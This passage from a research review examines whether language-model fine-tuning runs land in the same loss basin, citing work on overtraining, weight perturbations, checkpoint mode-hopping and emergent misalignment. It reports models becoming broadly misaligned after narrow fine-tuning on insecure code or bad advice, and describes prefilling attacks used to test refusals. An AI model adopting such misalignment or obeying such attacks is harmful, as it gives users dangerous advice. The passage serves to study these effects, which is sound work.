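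The claim that large language models stop training early is also less true than it was. A common rule for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation is to use about 20 training tokens per weight. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that Llama-2-7B was trained on 13 times that amount. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,900 per weight, which is more than 90 times what the rule recommends. If the conjecture is right, small models with very long pretraining should give more consistent fine-tuning runs than larger models that reach the same loss on less data.

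"Close to convergence" may not describe the difference between BERT and RoBERTa. MultiBERT, a public reproduction of BERT, went through its pretraining text about 100 times, whereas a model that sees 15 trillion tokens once has had far more training but little repetition. It is unclear from the conjecture whether the number of tokens, the number of repetitions or the flatness of the loss curve should matter.

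Results on emergent misalignment are some evidence that fine-tuning runs can disagree even after long pretraining. Meta pretrained Llama-3.1-70B on about 15 trillion tokens, about ten times as many as the rule of 20 tokens per parameter suggests. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned it with two seeds, it became misaligned with one and not the other. But two runs can fall on opposite sides of a significance threshold without differing much.

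### Disturbing one of two identical copies

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured how large a disturbance it takes to send a run to a different basin. A new seed changes every later batch of data, so it cannot show how sensitive a network was at one particular moment. Their procedure changes the weights once and keeps everything else the same:

1. Train or fine-tune a network up to step t.
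2. Copy it and disturb the copy's weights, so that θ′ = θ + σε.
3. Train both networks on the same batches, in the same order and with the same random alterations to the data.
4. Measure the barrier between the two finished networks on the training loss.

Without the disturbance, the two copies finish identical. The direction ε is either random or the gradient from one extra batch, which imitates an additional training step. The size σ is relative to the network's random initial weights, so σ = 0.01 means a disturbance of about 1% of the size of those weights.

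Kwok and colleagues first trained a small image network, ResNet-20, from scratch on CIFAR-10. At the start of training, a disturbance of 0.01% produced a large barrier, and changing a single weight was enough to produce one. That change was smaller than the rounding differences between computers, which fits Ootani's finding that the number of processor threads can determine whether a network groks. The same disturbances had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, only a disturbance of about 10% produced a barrier.

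Matching up the two networks' neurons did not lower these barriers. Since the networks started out identical, Kwok and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks came to compute different functions.

Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable. Kwok and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, then did the reverse. When fine-tuning started from the end of pretraining, disturbances of up to 1% gave barriers of at most 0.01 in both experiments. When it started from a checkpoint 0.24% of the way through pretraining, the barriers were more like those of a network trained from scratch. For these image models, longer pretraining clearly helped runs reach the same basin.

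Longer pretraining did not lead the fine-tuning runs to the same weights. When the fine-tuning task was CIFAR-10, a disturbance of 0.001% left the two finished networks 39.4 apart in weight space, and a disturbance a thousand times larger left them 40.4 apart. Almost any disturbance was enough to separate the runs, but they stayed within a region with no loss barrier.

### Where more pretraining reduced stability

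The results for language models were different. Kwok and colleagues took MultiBERT checkpoints from 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 steps of pretraining and fine-tuned them on five tasks. In QNLI the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, and RTE is a small inference dataset. MRPC is about paraphrases and SST-2 about whether a film review is positive. The fifth task is CoLA. The table gives test accuracy after fine-tuning:

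| Task | From 20,000 steps | From 200,000 steps | From 2,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 84% | 89% | 91% |
| RTE | 64% | 64% | 66% |
| MRPC | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| SST-2 | 88% | 91% | 92% |
| CoLA | 72% | 77% | 84% |

The last checkpoint gave the best accuracy on every task. On QNLI and RTE, it also gave the largest barriers between fine-tuning runs, so those runs diverged from one another most easily.

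Kwok and colleagues suggest that the last checkpoint may have overfitted its pretraining data and become brittle. They cite its accuracy before fine-tuning, which was 44% on QNLI and 47% on RTE, compared with 52–54% for the earlier checkpoints. This evidence is weak because all of these scores are probably close to guessing, given that both tasks have two possible answers and the classifier head was presumably still untrained.

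OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights and published checkpoints, showed the same trend. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from checkpoints taken after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, and later checkpoints led to higher barriers.

The image and language results may differ because of the models' architecture rather than the type of data, since the ResNets are convolutional networks and the language models are transformers. Kwok and colleagues therefore also tested vision transformers. One had an extra round of training on ImageNet after its original pretraining, and its barriers were about ten times as high as those of a model of the same size without the extra round. This is only one comparison, and the extra round trained the model on a new task rather than continuing its original pretraining.

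The optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes, is another possible explanation. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned the ResNets with stochastic gradient descent, and the language models and vision transformers with AdamW, which scales the step for each weight separately. When they trained networks from scratch, those trained with AdamW were less stable. The optimiser could therefore explain part of the gap between the two groups of models, but not why a later MultiBERT checkpoint was less stable than an earlier one, since all the checkpoints were fine-tuned with AdamW.

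These experiments measure whether runs reach the same basin. Barriers were associated with differences in the networks' internal representations, but Kwok and colleagues did not test the language models on a dataset like HANS, so the consequences for OOD behaviour are unknown.

### Longer pretraining can make skills easier to damage

Springer and colleagues measured how well fine-tuned models performed, not whether fine-tuning runs agreed with each other. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with an AI assistant, choosing the best learning rate for each checkpoint. The base model improved throughout pretraining. But after fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. It performed at the level of a checkpoint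 trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They count any general skill outside the fine-tuning task as OOD, so a lower OOD score means the model has lost abilities, but it may not have switched to a different rule. When they fine-tuned OLMo-1B to answer questions about pictures, versions with more pretraining kept doing better on that task, while some of their OOD scores fell.

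The effect did not appear in a model with 7 billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per weight, whereas OLMo-1B showed the effect beyond about 2,500, so the larger model may not have had enough pretraining to show it.

The OLMo checkpoints come from a single run in which the learning rate kept falling, so later checkpoints differ in learning rate as well as in number of tokens. To separate the two, Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15 to 90 million weights from scratch, each on a different number of tokens and each with a learning rate that fell to zero. Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more damage to models with longer pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

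Suppose one model has a perplexity of 30, and another, pretrained for longer, has a perplexity of 28. If noise then adds 1 to the first model's perplexity and 4 to the second's, the model with longer pretraining ends up worse, at 32 rather than 31. Overtraining begins when the extra damage exceeds the improvement from longer pretraining. A lower learning rate during fine-tuning can postpone that point, though sometimes the model then learns the new task less well.

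Springer and colleagues derive the same pattern for a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. If the network has d inputs and the noise has size γ, learning a feature of strength s changes the loss after noise by at least

(2dγ² − s) × s.

Learning a feature of strength s removes an error of s², but noise can then damage that feature, which adds at least 2dγ²s to the loss. If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 0.2 removes 0.04 and adds at least 0.1, so the loss after noise rises by at least 0.06. A network that keeps training eventually reaches features so weak that the added sensitivity to noise outweighs the error removed.

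Greater sensitivity might also explain the higher barriers in *The Butterfly Effect*. Song and Zheng give an upper limit for the barrier halfway between two models:

barrier at the midpoint ≤ (C/8) × (distance between the models)²,

where C is the greatest curvature of the loss surface. If longer pretraining doubles C, runs that end equally far apart can have a barrier twice as high. This is only a limit, and a steeper surface need not have a ridge between two models, so the connection is plausible but unproven.

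### The learning rate during pretraining

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the greater sensitivity to the falling learning rate. Their explanation starts from the fact that gradient descent can't settle in a minimum that is too sharp for its learning rate. On a simple bowl-shaped loss ½sθ², a step with learning rate η changes the weight θ to (1 − ηs)θ. The weight approaches the minimum only if the curvature s is below 2/η. If s is above that limit, the weight jumps back and forth across the minimum in growing steps. Lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the limit from 200 to 2,000.

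In many networks, sharpness rises during training until it reaches this limit. Lowering the learning rate raises the limit, so a model can move into a sharper region near the end of pretraining, where fine-tuning does more damage. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this has not been definitively proven for large language models, although several studies have found that sharpness increases as the learning rate falls.

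*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) supports this account with interventions on pretraining. It reports that penalising sharp regions during pretraining delayed overtraining in models with 60 million weights. A higher peak learning rate and a shorter final decay also gave a better balance between learning a new task and keeping old skills.

The falling learning rate probably doesn't fully explain why sensitivity increases with longer pretraining. In Springer and colleagues' small models, the learning rate fell to zero in every run, and sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens. But longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates, so the effects of learning rate and token count are hard to separate completely.

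### Equal pretraining loss, different results

Two models can have the same pretraining loss and generalise differently, which the conjecture doesn't account for when it treats more pretraining as simply moving a model deeper into a basin. *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that pretraining text comes from many sources, such as code, mathematics and web pages, each with its own loss surface. The average loss can be low because the model is close to a minimum for every source, or because it is at a compromise between minima that are far apart.

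For simple bowl-shaped losses they show that

expected loss on a new task = pretraining loss + (a/K) × σ²,

where a is the curvature, K is the number of sources and σ² measures how widely the sources' minima are spread. With a = 1 and K = 10, a spread of 2 adds 0.2 and a spread of 0.5 adds only 0.05. The formula assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the pretraining sources, so it promises nothing for a task of a very different kind.

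Ordinary training often computes gradients for several batches at the same weights, adds them up and takes one step. The Nexus method instead takes a small step after each batch, so it computes each gradient at slightly different weights. It then passes the total movement to the usual optimiser. On average, this favours weights where the gradients from different batches point in similar directions, which should bring the minima closer together.

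Chen and colleagues trained two models with about 3 billion weights, one with AdamW alone and one with Nexus added. Their pretraining losses were almost equal, at 1.606 and 1.602. The Nexus model scored 59% on GSM8K, compared with 44% for the other model, and averaged 40.3% over eight tests, compared with 37.1%. But it was 3.2 points less accurate on a set of difficult science questions, and a pair of models with about a billion weights differed by only 2 points on GSM8K.

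These scores show that pretraining loss doesn't fully describe the model that fine-tuning starts from. They were measured before any fine-tuning, so they don't show whether Nexus makes different fine-tuning runs give similar results.

The choice of pretraining optimiser can reverse the effect of longer pretraining. Muon, a newer optimiser, changes a weight matrix by the same amount in every direction in which the gradient acts, whereas ordinary gradient descent changes it more in some directions than in others. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) pretrained nearly 600 models with Muon or AdamW and fine-tuned them in about 29,000 runs. They judged each pretrained model by how well it could learn a new task for a given loss of its old skills.

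Muon gave a lower pretraining loss than AdamW at every amount of data, but after fine-tuning it did better only when pretraining had been short. On a set of mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 pretraining tokens per weight in models with 30 million weights, and at 10 tokens per weight in models with 600 million.

Li and colleagues attribute this to how robust the models' answers are. They take the gap between a model's score for the right next token and its average score for the wrong ones, then divide it by the spread of the wrong tokens' scores. If the right token scores 10 and the wrong ones average 4 with a spread of 2, the ratio is 3. A higher ratio means changes to the scores are less likely to put a wrong token first. Muon had the higher ratio after short pretraining and AdamW after long pretraining, which matches the fine-tuning results.

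### Where the optimiser and learning rate take a run

Different optimisers may also lead to different regions of the loss surface. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) construct a small network in which AdamW and Muon both reach zero loss, but every path between their solutions, straight or curved, passes through higher loss. In experiments with OpenAI's language model GPT-2, they find a substantial barrier on the straight line between an AdamW model and a Muon model, although a curved low-loss path joins them. These models shared no pretraining, so the barrier doesn't show that two fine-tuning runs would separate just because they used different optimisers.

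Changing optimiser between pretraining and fine-tuning may itself worsen results. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning worked best with the optimiser used for pretraining, and that switching did less harm with LoRA. Li and colleagues also found that keeping the same optimiser worked best for models pretrained with AdamW, but neither optimiser was consistently better for models pretrained with Muon.

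Other settings have less certain effects. Kwok and colleagues found that raising the learning rate more slowly at the start of training made networks more stable, as did making them wider and shallower. They describe the effects of batch size and weight decay one way in the main text and the opposite way in the appendix.

The fine-tuning learning rate has a clearer effect on OOD scores. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four language models with about a billion weights each on Anthropic-HH at several learning rates, and compared them at the same training loss. Models fine-tuned at higher learning rates had lost more of their general skills. Their internal representations had also rotated further from those of the pretrained model, and most of this difference arose early in fine-tuning.

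Larger steps change the representations more for the same drop in training loss, so models with the same loss can differ. Doubling the size of a step roughly doubles the change in the representations but less than doubles the drop in loss. Suppose a small step lowers the loss by 1 and moves the representations by 1, and a step twice as large lowers the loss by 1.5 and moves them by 2. Lowering the loss by 3 then takes three small steps, which move the representations by 3, or two large steps, which move them by 4.

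A low learning rate therefore helps a model keep what it learned in pretraining. Lubana and colleagues' image classifiers, for example, usually kept relying on the spurious box unless the learning rate was high. Staying in the pretrained basin can make fine-tuning more predictable while preserving a wrong rule.

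## Does the pretraining checkpoint a run starts from decide how it generalises?

Two checkpoints of one pretraining run can have almost the same loss and benchmark scores and still react differently to the same fine-tuning data. Most of the evidence comes from Wen and colleagues, who followed the open language models OLMo3 (7 and 32 billion weights) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion) through pretraining. All four models had 9 to 90 times as much pretraining data as the rule of 20 tokens per weight recommends, so undertraining is unlikely to explain the results.

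### Six tests with a tempting wrong answer

Like HANS, each test contains questions on which a shallow rule and the intended rule give different answers. Examples of all six are below.

| Test | Prompt | Shallow answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped answer | Film reviews labelled the wrong way round, then "a smile on your face" | Positive | Negative |
| Repetitive answer | Algebra problems whose answers are all 83, then 89 = 73 + a | 83 | 16 |
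| Successive answer | Sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3, then 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Truthy answer | Obviously true or false claims, then the claim that a day on Mercury is longer than its year | False | True |
| Intuitive answer | A bat and a ball cost 110 cents, and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. How much is the ball? | 10 cents | 5 cents |
| Persona | At least 90 unremarkable facts about Hitler, given as answers in the first person, then a question about his doctor | None fixed | Theo Morell |

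In every test except the persona one, Wen and colleagues compare the probabilities the model gives to the shallow answer and the correct one, so presenting an answer badly doesn't lower a model's score.

The sharpest swing they describe came from a version of the successive test called "answer+1". Each prompt contains 32 solved sums whose answers run from 1 to 32, followed by one of 494 questions, such as 68 − 62. A model that continues the pattern answers 33, and one that does the sum answers 6. OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. At the middle checkpoint it preferred the pattern to the correct answer every time, although the training loss and common benchmark scores were steady. Wen and colleagues call this repeated switching mode-hopping.

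The design of the test probably makes the swing larger. The next number in the pattern is always 33, so a general rise in the model's tendency to answer 33 can change hundreds of answers at once. The persona test has a similar weakness because it asks only five questions about each person. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, OLMo3-32B named Hitler about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on the further questions swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints, and a change on about four questions would be enough to cause that.

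According to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), the 32B model processes about 8.4 million tokens per step, so the 20 billion tokens between the checkpoints at 81% and 0% are about 2,400 steps. This is 0.4% of the pretraining run, but nearly four times the length of the 640-step fine-tuning run in which Ren and colleagues saw accuracy dip and recover.

### The same fine-tuning from different checkpoints

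Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a series of OLMo3 pretraining checkpoints on insecure code. They then asked general questions, such as what to do about an annoying husband, and measured how much the probability of the misaligned answer choices had changed. Fine-tuning switched repeatedly between raising and lowering that probability from earlier to later checkpoints, so whether insecure code produced emergent misalignment depended on which checkpoint was fine-tuned.

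They found similar swings in out-of-context reasoning, the ability to infer what the training data imply but never state. In one task, they fine-tuned models on the inputs and outputs of a Python function with a meaningless name. In one example, 17 plus the function's value at −46 equals −40, which fits a function that subtracts 11. The model then has to describe the function in words and in code. In the other task, the training data give distances and directions between real cities and "city123", and the model has to name the hidden city. A model can fit either dataset by memorising the examples, but to answer the test questions it has to connect those examples to a function or city it already knows.

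Wen and colleagues conjecture that the internal representations a model needs to connect ideas, such as insecure code and bad intentions, break and recover during pretraining. If so, a checkpoint without a usable link between those two would learn to write insecure code and change little otherwise. Zhang and colleagues found some indirect support. A model's internal activations on the test questions, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, could predict its fine-grained alignment scores afterwards. This suggests that the starting model contains information about the outcome, but it does not show that the relevant representations come and go between checkpoints.

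Averaging the results over four seeds reduces the variation between seeds but doesn't remove it, so the slightly negative changes may partly be chance. The study also runs fine-tuning tests of this kind only on insecure code and the two reasoning tasks, far fewer datasets than it uses for the prompting tests.

### Two checkpoints after identical post-training

Wen and colleagues wanted to see whether the prompting tests could help choose a starting point. They picked two OLMo3-32B checkpoints, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did consistently well on the tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did consistently badly. They gave both the same post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant.

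One experiment used mathematics problems with worked reasoning for fine-tuning, following Ren and colleagues' recipe, and tested the models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3% and the later one 29.8%. The other used 49,000 general examples and 1,000 that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Wen and colleagues then tried prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the first few words of a compliant answer and the model has to continue from there. The earlier checkpoint resisted 53% of them and the later one 21%.

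The earlier checkpoint also generalised better than several checkpoints near the two being compared, and better than the final pretraining checkpoint. More pretraining improved performance on the kind of task used in post-training, but not on GPQA or against the attacks. Catastrophic overtraining looks similar but is probably not the cause, because the 32B model had seen only about 150 tokens per parameter by the later checkpoint, far fewer than OLMo-1B had when it showed that effect.

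Because Wen and colleagues chose the two checkpoints for their extreme scores, the gaps don't indicate how much two ordinary checkpoints would differ. The checkpoints weren't chosen for their GPQA or attack results, so those gaps are still evidence that the prompting tests have some predictive value. But with one selected pair, even useless tests would have a fair chance of picking the better starting point. The GPQA gap is also modest, at about 13 questions if they used the 198-question Diamond subset, as Ren and colleagues did. The comparison covers only supervised fine-tuning on sample answers. Wen and colleagues report in the first version of the study (May 2026) that they also tried reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards for good answers, but the model's written reasoning quickly shrank and the attempt failed.

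On ordinary benchmarks, the starting checkpoint seems to matter less. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI, applies almost the same fine-tuning to 23 pretraining checkpoints of a model with 30 billion weights. Checkpoints that scored higher before fine-tuning did not always score higher afterwards. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores (1 means the same order) was 0.80 among 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.44 among 10 later ones. But average scores after fine-tuning mostly rose as pretraining went on, and the largest fall between neighbouring checkpoints within either group was 0.9 points. Each checkpoint had only one fine-tuning seed, so even that fall may be noise. Scores on particular questions may have swung more, but the averages show nothing like the collapse on "answer+1".

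### Changing the starting point on purpose

The OLMo3 checkpoints differ in many unknown ways, so comparing them cannot show what makes one a better starting point. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) deliberately varied only the kind of text a model saw late in its training, before instruction training. They made six copies of a one-billion-weight OLMo-2 model that had been pretrained on 49 billion tokens, and trained each copy on 500 million tokens of a single kind of text, such as general web pages, mathematics or discussions of unsafe requests and how to correct them. All six copies then had the same instruction training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, followed by the same training on pairs of better and worse answers.

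After instruction training, the copies were within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. Training on pairs of answers then lowered the web-text copy's refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points and the safety-text copy's by 24.0, averaged over three seeds. The other four copies gained little or no protection compared with the web-text copy. Models that score about the same before a training stage can therefore change by different amounts during it.

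The safety text had this effect only when it came last, and the effect almost disappeared when the final stretch was only a few hundredths of a per cent of the earlier training. The 20 billion tokens before OLMo3-32B's collapse were about 0.9% of its training up to that point, close to the 1% in Lu and colleagues' main experiment. But those 20 billion tokens were a random sample of the usual mixture, while Lu and colleagues used a single kind of text, so their result does not explain why ordinary pretraining data would cause a collapse.

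### Noise, metrics and unstable training

Wen and colleagues tested several simpler explanations for mode-hopping, including the possibility that all scores fluctuate during pretraining. They found that accuracy was stable on ten common datasets, including film reviews with their correct labels. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, found ordinary scores less steady. Scores fluctuated persistently in models with up to 13 billion weights, and larger models were not reliably steadier. But in the largest model, scores for each type of task had a standard deviation of only 0.5 to 2.9 percentage points over the last fifth of pretraining, which is far too small to explain a fall from 81% to zero.

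The choice of metric doesn't explain the swings either. They remained when Wen and colleagues replaced accuracy with the difference between the probabilities of the correct and wrong answers.

Another possibility is that training bounces between the sides of a steep valley in the loss surface, so the saved model's answers depend on the exact training step it comes from. If so, one more step should often change the answers. When Wen and colleagues tried this, the answers barely changed at any batch size or learning rate they used.

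This makes rapid bouncing unlikely, but a single step is little evidence about changes that build up over 2,400 steps. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) disturbed the weights of a small language model by an amount of order 10⁻⁵, then continued training it and an undisturbed copy on the same batches. After 200 steps, the two models' most likely next tokens differed in 35.7% of cases, with almost no difference in loss. The same disturbance at a more stable checkpoint had little effect.

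However, individual answers changed in both directions in Liu and colleagues' experiment. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, 28 of 200 answers changed while accuracy stayed at 56%. In mode-hopping, by contrast, the answers to one test mostly change in the same direction. Slowly growing instability could start a mode-hop, but something else has to explain why most of the answers change in the same direction.

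Wen and colleagues also averaged the weights of five consecutive checkpoints. If the checkpoints were scattered around a stable solution that generalises well, their average should be close to it. Averaging reduced the swings on the successive test but did not remove them. Averaging more checkpoints might reduce them further, since Nishida and colleagues found that scores became steadier as they combined more checkpoints, up to 20.

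### Competition for limited capacity

Wen and colleagues propose that general solutions compete for a network's limited capacity with shallow ones learnt early in pretraining, and that the data in each stretch of pretraining influence which wins. Differences between small and large models fit this account. OLMo3-7B scored close to 0% on a letter-counting version of the repetitive test throughout pretraining, whereas OLMo3-32B often gave correct answers but sometimes suddenly lost the ability. But the larger models had no advantage over smaller ones trained with the same amount of computation, rather than on the same number of tokens, so size alone doesn't determine which solution wins.

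The idea of competition for capacity draws on *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, in which Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies and tested whether they could recall details such as birthplaces. A model with 410 million weights recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the data or less, but about 80% of the details when they made up 40%. More training barely helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the data, a smaller model saw each one about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing.

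In their theory, an ideal model uses each unit of capacity where it lowers the average loss most. It learns the biographies only if

r × p > (1 − r) × w,

where r is the share of biographies in the data, p is the reduction in loss on biographies from one more unit of capacity, and w is the corresponding reduction on web text. Suppose that p is 20 and w is 5, in arbitrary units. If r is 0.1, the biographies are worth 2 and web text 4.5, so all the capacity goes to web text. If r is 0.3, the values are 6 and 3.5, and the biographies come first. Larger models have already learnt more of the web text, so w is smaller for them. With w at 1, even a 10% share of biographies is worth learning. A small change in the mixture or the size of the model can therefore cause a large change in what the model learns.

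The same theory explains an experiment in which removing data improved recall. Gu and colleagues kept only 56.25% of the biographies, so that each appeared more often, and recall over the original set rose from almost zero to 39.8%. When they kept 62.5%, recall was again almost zero.

These comparisons are between separately trained models, each with a fixed mixture, so they do not show one model switching back and forth. For a fixed mixture and model size, the theory predicts one best use of capacity. It could explain mode-hopping if a model were so close to a threshold that small differences in recent data could push it across. However, OLMo3's pretraining data come in random order from a fixed mixture, so any two stretches of 20 billion tokens should be very similar on average. It is hard to see why one stretch would favour counting upwards and the next arithmetic.

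The best evidence that data matter comes from a small experiment by Wen and colleagues, who continued pretraining an OLMo3-32B checkpoint on three kinds of data. Randomly chosen text led to the usual swings on "answer+1". Text that had encouraged pattern-matching during the original run kept the model matching patterns, and text that had encouraged generalisation kept it generalising. The content of the data can therefore influence the outcome, which the original run alone could not show. But Wen and colleagues used the same test to select the data and to judge the result, and they call the experiment preliminary. The experiment also does not identify what the texts in each selected set had in common. In their May abstract, Wen and colleagues wrote that the data in each stretch "decides" which circuits win, but in the September abstract they wrote "may decide".

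### A checkpoint has no single mode

A checkpoint that generalises on one dataset may still rely on a shallow rule on another. On the flipped-answer test, checkpoints' results on SST-2 and IMDB, two sets of film reviews, had a correlation of only 0.43, and the correlation between sentiment and topic datasets was close to zero. Results on paraphrased versions of the same dataset were strongly correlated, so the variation between checkpoints on one dataset is not just random. Wen and colleagues suggest that shallow cues explain why results differ between the two review sets, since IMDB reviews are longer and contain more words such as "happy" and "sad".

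Correlations were higher in larger models but still usually low. This makes it harder to choose a starting checkpoint, because a good score on "answer+1" may be a poor guide to results on a fine-tuning task with different shallow cues. The two checkpoints in the post-training comparison were therefore unusual in doing consistently well or badly.

Wen and colleagues also looked for a measure of the network's internals that would predict which checkpoints generalise. They tried measures of how complex the activations and gradients are, how concentrated the curvature is in one direction, and how similar the gradients from different examples are. For each measure they picked the layer that worked best, and the average correlations with performance were between 0.35 and 0.56 in absolute value, but doing the same with random values gave 0.4. Some checkpoints that generalised well had complex activations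 and others had simple ones, which counts against the common belief that simpler solutions generalise better.

### From different starting points to a shift within one run

The starting checkpoint clearly influences how a fine-tuned model generalises, but it does not fully decide it, because runs from identical weights can generalise differently with different random seeds. Wen and colleagues' results do not show how suddenly behaviour changed during each fine-tuning run.

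Two checkpoints might give different results after the same insecure-code training because their runs shift abruptly at different steps, and only one has shifted by the time of the test. Schreiber and Goldstein saw something similar with two seeds of Qwen3-235B, whose last safe checkpoints were at steps 12 and 24. A single test at step 18 could have found one run misaligned and the other safe, although both ended up misaligned. A delay would not explain why some runs became safer than their starting checkpoints, but those changes were small.

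The two runs could equally have moved apart smoothly from the first step. Mode-hopping could also have a different cause from shifts during fine-tuning, because it occurs over thousands of steps on a broad mixture of text, while the insecure-code runs last tens or hundreds of steps on one narrow task.

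## Is a sudden shift a move from one basin to another?

Several processes could produce the same sudden jump in a plot of OOD behaviour, and a move into another basin is the most intuitive explanation. The five accounts below differ in how the training loss should change along the straight line between a checkpoint saved just before the shift and one saved just after.

| Account | What happens | Training loss on the line |
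|---|---|---|
| Barrier crossing | The run gets over a ridge into another basin | Rises in the middle |
| Valley drift | The weights move along a flat valley in which OOD behaviour varies | Stays level |
| Delayed growth | A weak component of the network strengthens slowly, then fast | Falls towards the later checkpoint |
| Policy selection | Training changes which of several existing behaviours the model expresses | Probably falls |
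| Threshold effect | A smooth change crosses the cut-off of a metric | No particular shape |

The accounts can also combine. For example, a run might drift steadily along a valley while a metric with a cut-off makes the change look sudden.

No published study appears to measure this line for a shift during fine-tuning. The closest studies interpolate between finished models. *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), by Yujia Qin and colleagues, joins models that differ in data order, starting weights or task. *Analyzing and Reducing Catastrophic Forgetting in Parameter Efficient Tuning* (2024) trains a model on a series of tasks with LoRA and joins its weights after one task to those after the next. Some points on that line had better average performance across the old and new tasks than either end. So even a change of task need not take a model across a barrier,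 but this is only weak evidence about a shift within one task.

### Crossing a barrier

Each training step follows the gradient from a small batch of examples, so its direction is partly random, and a high learning rate makes the step longer. Either the randomness or the longer step could carry a run over a ridge that it would not cross by following the gradient of the full training loss. If sudden shifts happen this way, they should be more common at high learning rates, and averaging the weights from before and after a shift should give a model that does badly even on the training data.

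Some earlier results fit this account. Lubana and colleagues needed a large learning rate to make their image classifier ignore the spurious box, and a barrier then separated the resulting model from the original. Juneja and colleagues saw some QQP models drift from one cluster towards the other. Schreiber and Goldstein greatly reduced misalignment in GPT-4o by lowering the learning rate, though smaller steps would also slow a change that involved no barrier.

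Other results are evidence against the idea that a sudden shift is a move between basins. In Kwok and colleagues' experiments, disturbances of up to 1% did not push fine-tuning runs of pretrained image networks into a different basin, although language models were less stable. One extra step of pretraining barely changed OLMo3's answers, so a single step over a ridge is unlikely to cause mode-hopping.

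### A search for a better-aligned minimum

Zhang and colleagues looked for a basin where a model fits the same data as misaligned models equally well but behaves better on other inputs. Such a basin may exist if misaligned models sit in a separate one.

They began by comparing training loss with broad misalignment. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, its coding version and Microsoft's Phi-4 on narrow datasets such as insecure code, risky financial advice and bad advice on car maintenance. Other language models scored the answers to unrelated questions from 0 to 100 for alignment and for harmlessness. In most cases, misalignment rose roughly in proportion to the fall in the logarithm of the training loss. The plots use final losses, so they do not show how suddenly misalignment appeared within any one run.

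Two of the datasets contained human answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most down-voted answers made the model more misaligned, but even the most up-voted ones had some effect. Part of the decline may therefore come from fine-tuning itself rather than anything bad in the data.

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, with or without restarts that raised it again, and others raised and lowered it in cycles. Raising the rate partway through might let a run leave one minimum and settle in another.

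The runs were compared by their "Max Score Difference", the largest gap in alignment score between two runs where the higher-scoring run also had the lower training loss. For example, a run with a loss of 0.8 and a score of 70 would beat one with a loss of 0.9 and a score of 64 by 6 points. A large value would suggest that the better run had found a different minimum.

The largest difference shrank as Zhang and colleagues added questions. On questions about harmful topics, the largest difference in harmlessness fell from 15.7 points with 24 questions to 2.1 with 320. On general user questions, the largest difference fell from 18.8 points with 24 to 4.1 with 200. Noise would produce this pattern, especially because the measure is the largest of many differences. They conclude that no schedule led to a clearly better-aligned minimum at a similar or lower loss.

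Zhang and colleagues grant that the runs may all share one minimum, or may sit in several minima that are all misaligned. In slides about the study, they add that they may not have found meaningfully different minima. They did not measure barriers between the runs, which could have helped to distinguish these possibilities, and they leave the sharpness of the loss surface to future work. The schedules may also have been too similar in effect, since the training losses ended up close together. The search covered only LoRA fine-tuning of one model on one dataset.

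Across the schedules, training loss correlated more strongly with the alignment score on the 320 harmfulness questions (0.84) than on the 200 general ones (0.51). Loss therefore accounts for about 71% of the variance between runs on the harmfulness questions and 26% on the general ones, so other factors may also influence behaviour in ordinary conversation.

A better-aligned solution, with misalignment confined to the training topic, apparently exists. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Anna Soligo and colleagues, which found that models learn general misalignment more easily than this narrow kind, and that the general solution is more stable. The difficulty may be in reaching the narrow solution rather than in crossing between equally good basins.

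### Why learning one thing changes another

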